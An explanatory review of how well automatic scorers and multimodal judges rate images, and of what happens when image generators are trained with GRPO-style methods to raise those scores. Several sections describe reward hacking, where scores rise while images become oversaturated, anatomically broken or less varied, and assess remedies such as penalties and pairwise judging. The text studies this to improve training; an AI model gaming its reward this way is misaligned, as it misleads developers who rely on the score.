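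Scoring each image separately may be part of the difficulty. A designer might choose a poster because its text is legible and the other poster's isn't, but a reward model has to score each image without the other as input. When Zhu and colleagues trained their own program on the designers' choices, giving it both images together raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 61.1%.

None of the six judges was a frontier model, and the largest had about 33 billion parameters. The results show that small open models and older reward models are poor substitutes for designers, but not how well the best current models would do.

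### Whether judges weigh things as people do

An automatic scorer can agree with people about which image is better while relying on different qualities. *What Makes a Good Generated Image* examined this with models from 2024. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images on six qualities and overall. PickScore, a small specialised program, matched their overall judgements at least as well as two much larger general models, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

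People's overall ratings were strongly linked to their ratings of every quality except the presence of the requested objects, but that quality mattered a good deal in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings. People's ratings of the six qualities tended to rise and fall together, while GPT-4o's were almost unrelated to one another.

The paper treats this as a shortcoming of the models, but it may come partly from how the human ratings were collected. The same person answered all seven questions about a pair, so a rater who liked one image may have favored it on several questions for that reason alone. Having different people rate each quality would show how much of the pattern remains without this effect.

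The paper's anatomy test is clearer because it has right answers. The researchers rendered 3D figures with either normal or impossible joint positions. A person classified 78.2% correctly, and none of the general models exceeded 52.0%. The models tended to mark energetic poses, such as kicking a football, as impossible. A model can therefore have a respectable overall correlation and still judge something specific, such as anatomy, poorly, though these models are two years old and newer ones may do much better.

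### Judges that disagree with each other

Different judges can also value the same thing differently. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, compared written critiques of photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for advice. Four multimodal judges saw a photograph, a human critique and a critique by a model, without being told which was which, and chose the more useful one. The table shows how often each judge chose the model's critique, based on 100 photographs per row:

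| Critique written by | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73% | 39% | 11% | 11% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81% | 38% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95% | 78% | 73% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 91% | 84% | 79% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 99% | 97% | 85% |

GPT-4o judged the two small models' critiques to be better than human ones, while Claude Opus 5 judged them to be worse. The judges agreed much more about the strongest models, and all four ranked every large model above both small ones.

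Judges preferred the models' critiques partly because they were longer. The human critiques averaged 54 words and the models' 101 to 151. When Ghiasvand and colleagues asked the models for 30 to 60 words, each judge's average preference for the models' critiques fell by 6 to 19 points. The models also covered more aspects of each photograph. All nine models in the wider study mentioned composition in more than 97% of their critiques, while people mentioned it in 48% of theirs and usually picked out a few points that mattered for that photograph.

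The judges largely agreed on how similar two critiques were in substance, and two human annotators gave similar ratings, so misreading the text alone doesn't explain the judges' disagreement. They disagreed about what makes a critique useful. Because the annotators rated only similarity, the study doesn't show which judge comes closest to what photographers want. The obvious check would have been to ask the photographers who posted the pictures.

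### Judging whether an image suits its purpose

*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents 301 cases in which a program has to decide whether an image suits a stated use, audience or culture. An attractive image can still be unsuitable. For example, a model approved a mourning dress as festive evening wear because of its elegant shape and fabric.

| Program | Correct | Answered "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
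| Claude Opus 5 | 91.7% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 42.2% | 45% |
| ArtQuant-APDD (aesthetic specialist) | 29.6% | 59% |
| ArtiMuse (aesthetic specialist) | 19.6% | 63% |
| AesExpert (aesthetic specialist) | 18.3% | 67% |

The correct answer was "yes" in 38% of the yes/no cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 62% of the time. The specialist models, which developers had trained to score or critique images, did far worse. They even did worse than random guessing, which would have been right about 48% of the time if it answered "yes" as often as ArtQuant-APDD did.

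Scores that low suggest that the cases mislead weaker programs. Hu and colleagues kept 301 of 1,060 candidate cases, and one requirement was that image quality alone couldn't determine the answer. A program that favors attractive pictures will repeatedly fail such cases, though it might do reasonably well on an ordinary mix of requests. The researchers also counted unreadable answers as wrong, which may have lowered some scores.

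The frontier models did well, and they have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 got 72.8%, 19 points less than its successor. This is another reason not to assume that frontier models would do as badly on the designers' posters as the small judges did. But suitability cases have an agreed answer that depends on knowledge, such as what people wear to funerals, and knowledge helps less when five designers split 3–2 over two acceptable posters.

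Identifying what is wrong with a design is harder still. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-BENCH*, tested 12 models on web pages and found that the models agreed moderately with professional designers' scores. For another task, the researchers damaged pages in controlled ways, for example by breaking the spacing, and asked models to spot the damaged version, name every type of fault and locate each one. The best model did all three correctly in only 24.7% of cases.

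That figure understates performance at the individual stages, because a single error at any stage counts as a complete failure. A model that succeeded at each of the three stages 63% of the time, independently, would complete all three 25% of the time. Still, a designer who asks such a model what to fix will often get an answer that is at least partly wrong. Correct diagnoses and successful repairs also didn't consistently occur together.

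### Where scorers are useful

Like people, scorers do better when images differ a lot. HPS v2 reached 83.3% accuracy on a test that included images from weak models, while the later HPSv2.1 matched the designers only 54.3% of the time on images from four strong models. The comparison is rough because the tests also used different types of images and different raters. Still, it is reasonable to use a scorer to remove plainly bad images before anyone looks at the rest.

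Scorers can also estimate what a large group likes on average, because random errors cancel out across many images. Suppose a scorer's error on any one image is typically 3 points, and two image models truly differ by 0.5 points on average. The error in the estimated difference is typically 1.3 points with 10 images from each model, which is too large to detect the difference, but falls to about 0.13 points with 1,000 images from each, which is small enough to detect it.

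Averaging scores over many images doesn't remove a scorer's bias. If the scorer adds a point to every glossy picture and only one of two models makes glossy pictures, that model's average will stay inflated no matter how many images the developer tests. Developers can check for this by collecting human ratings of a few hundred images from each model and seeing whether the scorer overrates one model more than the other.

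The choice of cut-off also affects which art is kept. LAION's predictor gave Picasso's works a median score of 5.51 and WikiArt's abstract paintings 4.94. A cut-off of 4.5 would keep most of both, while 6.5 keeps one Picasso and no abstract paintings. But even the lower cut-off would discard more than half of the Metropolitan Museum's Greek and Roman images, which had a median of 4.29. Before deleting anything, a team could show people a random sample of the rejected images and ask how many are bad.

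## What happens when image models are trained to raise a score

Training an image model to raise a score is riskier than using the score to filter existing images, because the model can learn to make new kinds of image that score highly for the wrong reasons. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the result, known as reward hacking, in which scores rise while people find the images worse.

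### The training loop

Many recent projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that researchers first developed for language models. In 2025 two projects, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, adapted it for modern image models. One round goes like this:

1. The image model makes a group of images from one prompt, often eight or more. It starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step, with a little extra randomness at each step so that the images differ.
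2. A reward model scores each image.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Researchers call the result the image's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the image model so that the steps behind above-average images become slightly more likely and the steps behind below-average images less likely. A limit keeps each adjustment small.

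Training repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still describes essentially the same procedure.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny difference in scores, which may be noise, change the model as much as an obvious one. For example, if four jazz posters score 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Posters with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would get the same advantages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for much of the reward hacking they saw.

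### How a 60/40 split becomes one style

Suppose the original model makes half its jazz posters vivid and half muted, and 60% of people prefer vivid ones. A perfectly accurate scorer gives each vivid poster 0.6 and each muted one 0.4, the share of people who would choose it. If a fraction p of the posters are vivid, the average score is

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

The average score is 0.52 if 60% of the posters are vivid, to match people's tastes, and 0.60 if they all are. Replacing a muted poster with a vivid one always raises the average, so training continues until almost no muted posters are left. In a group with two posters of each kind, the advantages are +1 for vivid and −1 for muted, regardless of whether tastes split 60/40 or 99/1.

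A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the original. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the formula for where training with such a penalty should end up:

final odds = original odds × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

On the scale that reward models commonly use, a 60/40 preference is a score gap of 0.405, and e^0.405 is 1.5. If the original odds are even, the results are:

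| Penalty weight | Odds of vivid to muted | Vivid posters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| None | – | 100% |

A weight of 1 reproduces people's tastes here only because the original model made equal numbers of each kind. If it had made 80% muted posters, the same penalty would leave 73% muted, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the original mix of posters even when people prefer a different one. The weight also means little unless the scale of the scores is known, because multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the weight by ten.

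Developers differ on whether to use a penalty. Flow-GRPO includes one, as does *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave it out of *DanceGRPO* by default because it made little difference in their tests.

### Higher scores, stranger pictures

Xue's team trained FLUX, an openly released image model, to score well on HPS-v2.1, the reward model that barely beat guessing on the designers' posters. They repeated the training with a second score, from CLIP, which measures how well the image fits the prompt. GenEval checks whether an image has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

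| | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 66% |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 56% |
| Trained on both | 0.343 | 0.427 | 69% |

Training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score by more than a fifth, but the model followed prompts less well and its pictures looked "oily". The same training improved an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose GenEval score rose from 42% to 52%. Raising even a crude score may help a weak model because the model has so many obvious faults.

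Wang and colleagues trained FLUX on a similar scorer, HPSv2. The score kept rising, but from about step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. When they used a different scorer, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Training the same model on two accurate measures of the same human taste shouldn't produce such different results, so at least one of these looks, and probably both, comes from the scorer.

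*AdaGRPO* (2026) trains a model to raise its HPS-v3 score and presents such changes as improvements, including intricate ornament, vivid glowing elements and shiny reflections. Some people surely like them, but a higher HPS-v3 score can't show how many, because the model was trained to raise that score.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found a more basic fault. They trained a small model called Janus-Pro on HPS, on an object detector, on a prompt-matching model, and on HPS and the detector together. All four versions produced images with duplicated limbs, warped objects or bodies that merged into one another. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, one with such errors and one without, and checked which image each scorer rated higher:

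| Scorer | Correct, counting ties as half |
| --- | --- |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| HPS | 53% |
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 42% |

If a bent tennis racket scores as high as a whole one, training an image model to raise that score doesn't push it to draw rackets properly. Training on HPS still improved Janus-Pro's scores on WISE, a separate automatic test, from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism and from 0.38 to 0.61 for aesthetics.

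None of these studies appears to have tracked human ratings throughout training, so most of the evidence that quality falls as the score rises comes from automatic tests and example images. A team could test this directly at little expense by saving a copy of the model every 50 steps and asking the same people to compare each copy's images with the original model's. The team would then know to stop training when the raters' approval stops rising.

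### Measuring the loss of variety

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured variety with 3,200 prompts for different faces, art styles, layouts and tones (brightness, contrast and saturation). They trained FLUX for 300 steps with each method. A higher number means the images are more alike in the first column and more varied in the others.

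| | Similarity of faces | Art styles | Layouts | Tones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

When HPS-v2.1 was the only score used in training, both methods made the images more alike on every measure. Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of the original FLUX model's range of art styles. Twenty evaluators compared images from five models and chose the model whose images best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Random choices would give each model 20%.

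Chen and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and they took their Flow-GRPO settings from a run with a different scorer, so better settings might have done less damage. Most of their prompts asked for something specific, such as an elderly South Asian woman or a black-and-white picture, so the numbers reflect ignored requests as well as lost variety, as when a model makes every picture bright. Only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt, such as two tennis rackets on a table, where the model was free to vary the images.

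Training can reduce variety even when the score doesn't measure taste. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that mostly grades images as right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, while a measure of how much images for the same prompt differed fell from 21.8 to 15.6.

### What a perfect scorer would still get wrong

A better scorer could prevent some of this harm. Oversaturation, merged bodies and ignored requests for black and white suggest that the scorer gave high scores to images that most people wouldn't choose. But the scorer in the poster example made no errors, and training on it still removed the style that 40% of people preferred.

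That would count as progress in an ordinary test. Suppose every user firmly prefers one colour scheme. Before training, a poster has a 50% chance of suiting its user. Afterwards, all the posters are vivid and suit 60% of users. But image tools often show several pictures for each request. With four posters from the original model, a user has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of seeing at least one in the preferred colours. After training, that chance falls to 60%, however many posters the tool shows. With a penalty weight of 1, it would be 93% for four posters.

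Researchers could separate the two kinds of harm by having each rater compare images from the original and trained models many times. If the scorer is flawed, nearly everyone should prefer the original as training continues. If the scorer accurately measures average taste, most people should prefer the trained model, while the same minority keeps choosing the original. Researchers might be able to distinguish these cases using the individual votes of 20 evaluators, but not using only the total.

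### Krea's deliberately narrow taste

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, stopped trying to please everyone when it developed FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, the makers of FLUX. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model, released in 2025, "opinionated" and says it overcomes the oversaturated "AI look".

In a post about the model, Krea said that developers had concentrated on correctness, such as legible text and the right number of fingers, and had neglected style. It also blamed shared tools such as LAION's predictor, which it found strongly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. The bias towards women matches the audit of captions described earlier, though Krea was describing its own experience, not a controlled test. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the company also found that public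 preference datasets encouraged symmetry and bland composition, and that fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than a larger mixed collection.

Krea mainly argued that pooling people's choices works for anatomy and spelling, which have right answers, but not for taste. The personal-taste studies partly support this, but Krea has an interest in saying that its own product looks better. To test the claim, a team could train one copy of a model on a single art director's choices and another on the same number of pooled choices, then ask new people which copy's images they prefer.

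A narrow model also doesn't solve the 60/40 problem, because someone at the company has picked the winning style. It helps only if users can choose between models with different tastes. Krea seems to have moved on from this approach. In its 2026 report on Krea 2, it says it wants models that can span many aesthetics and that users can steer.

### How well the remedies work

Extra scorers help only if they detect problems that the first one misses. Adding CLIP to HPS-v2.1 restored FLUX's ability to follow prompts and most of its variety in tone and layout, but not in art style. With DanceGRPO, the range of styles was slightly narrower than with HPS-v2.1 alone. Hong and colleagues still got oversaturated images after adding an object detector to HPS. When they instead added a program that detects visual errors, realism on WISE rose from 0.45 to 0.58, although the aesthetic score fell from 0.61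 to 0.55.

Pref-GRPO has a multimodal judge compare every pair of images in a group, then scores each image by the share of comparisons it wins. With eight images per group, this increased scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per step. FLUX trained this way kept its original look and scored 69.5 on a test of how well images follow prompts, up from 61.3. FLUX trained on UnifiedReward's scores reached 63.6.

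To find out why, Wang's team converted UnifiedReward's own scores into wins and losses. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, so the format seems to matter. But the result on the prompt test rose only to 64.3, so most of the gain there came from using a different judge. The illusory advantage can't be the whole explanation, because Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and four nearly identical images still get widely spaced win rates. Win rates may help by limiting how much an image with an extreme score can gain. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65, while the top image in a clear ranking by wins gets 1.53.

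The team also reversed 10% of the judge's choices at random to imitate human disagreement, and the result fell only to 67.9. But two raters who started with the same answers and each reversed 10% of them at random would disagree on only 18% of pairs, compared with 22% in HPD v2 and 42% among the designers. Random reversals also don't imitate a minority with stable preferences. If the judge always picks what most people like, every vivid poster beats every muted one, and the muted ones disappear as before.

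**Selective penalties and rewards for variety.** GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of images, those that rank much higher on the training score than on two other scorers. It also resets the reference point to the current model from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't stop progress. A further term increases the advantage of good images that differ from the rest of their group. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval:

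| Training | GenEval | Variety | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | 21.8 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 94% | 15.9 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image | 81% | 21.7 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the variety term | 95% | 20.0 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 95% | 25.0 | 9.27 |

The second and third rows leave out the division by the standard deviation, but that change alone made little difference. The ordinary penalty protected variety but slowed learning. GARDO avoided most of that trade-off, which is the best evidence here that rewarding variety directly can work.

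It might do much less for minority tastes. The variety term applies only to images that score above their group's average, which keeps the model from learning to make strange, bad pictures. A muted poster scores below average whenever its group includes a vivid one, so the term wouldn't help it and would mainly encourage different kinds of vivid poster. Resetting the reference point could make this worse. With a penalty weight of 1, each full round of training multiplies the odds of vivid to muted by 1.5, so ten resets would raise the share of vivid posters from 60% to nearly 99%.

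Chen's team noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPS-v2.1's score for glossy images. Their method learns a similar correction automatically and applies it during training. The resulting model was at least as varied as the original FLUX on all four measures, and 20 evaluators chose its images as the best of five 48% of the time. However, the method's final stage lasted only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. A model that the team trained for 20 steps with another method also kept most of its variety, so some of the benefit may come from changing the model less. Comparing the methods at the same HPS-v2.1 score would help settle this.

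**Style settings.** Letting users choose a style is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses differences in taste. Midjourney lets people turn down its house style or adapt it to their own ratings. There is little direct evidence that this helps, since tailoring images to individual raters brought only a small gain in the study by Maerten's team. Many people may also never change a setting. If vivid is the default and one in ten of the 40% who prefer muted posters switches, the share of satisfied users rises from 60% to 64%. Switching also won't help if training has left the model unable to make a muted poster.
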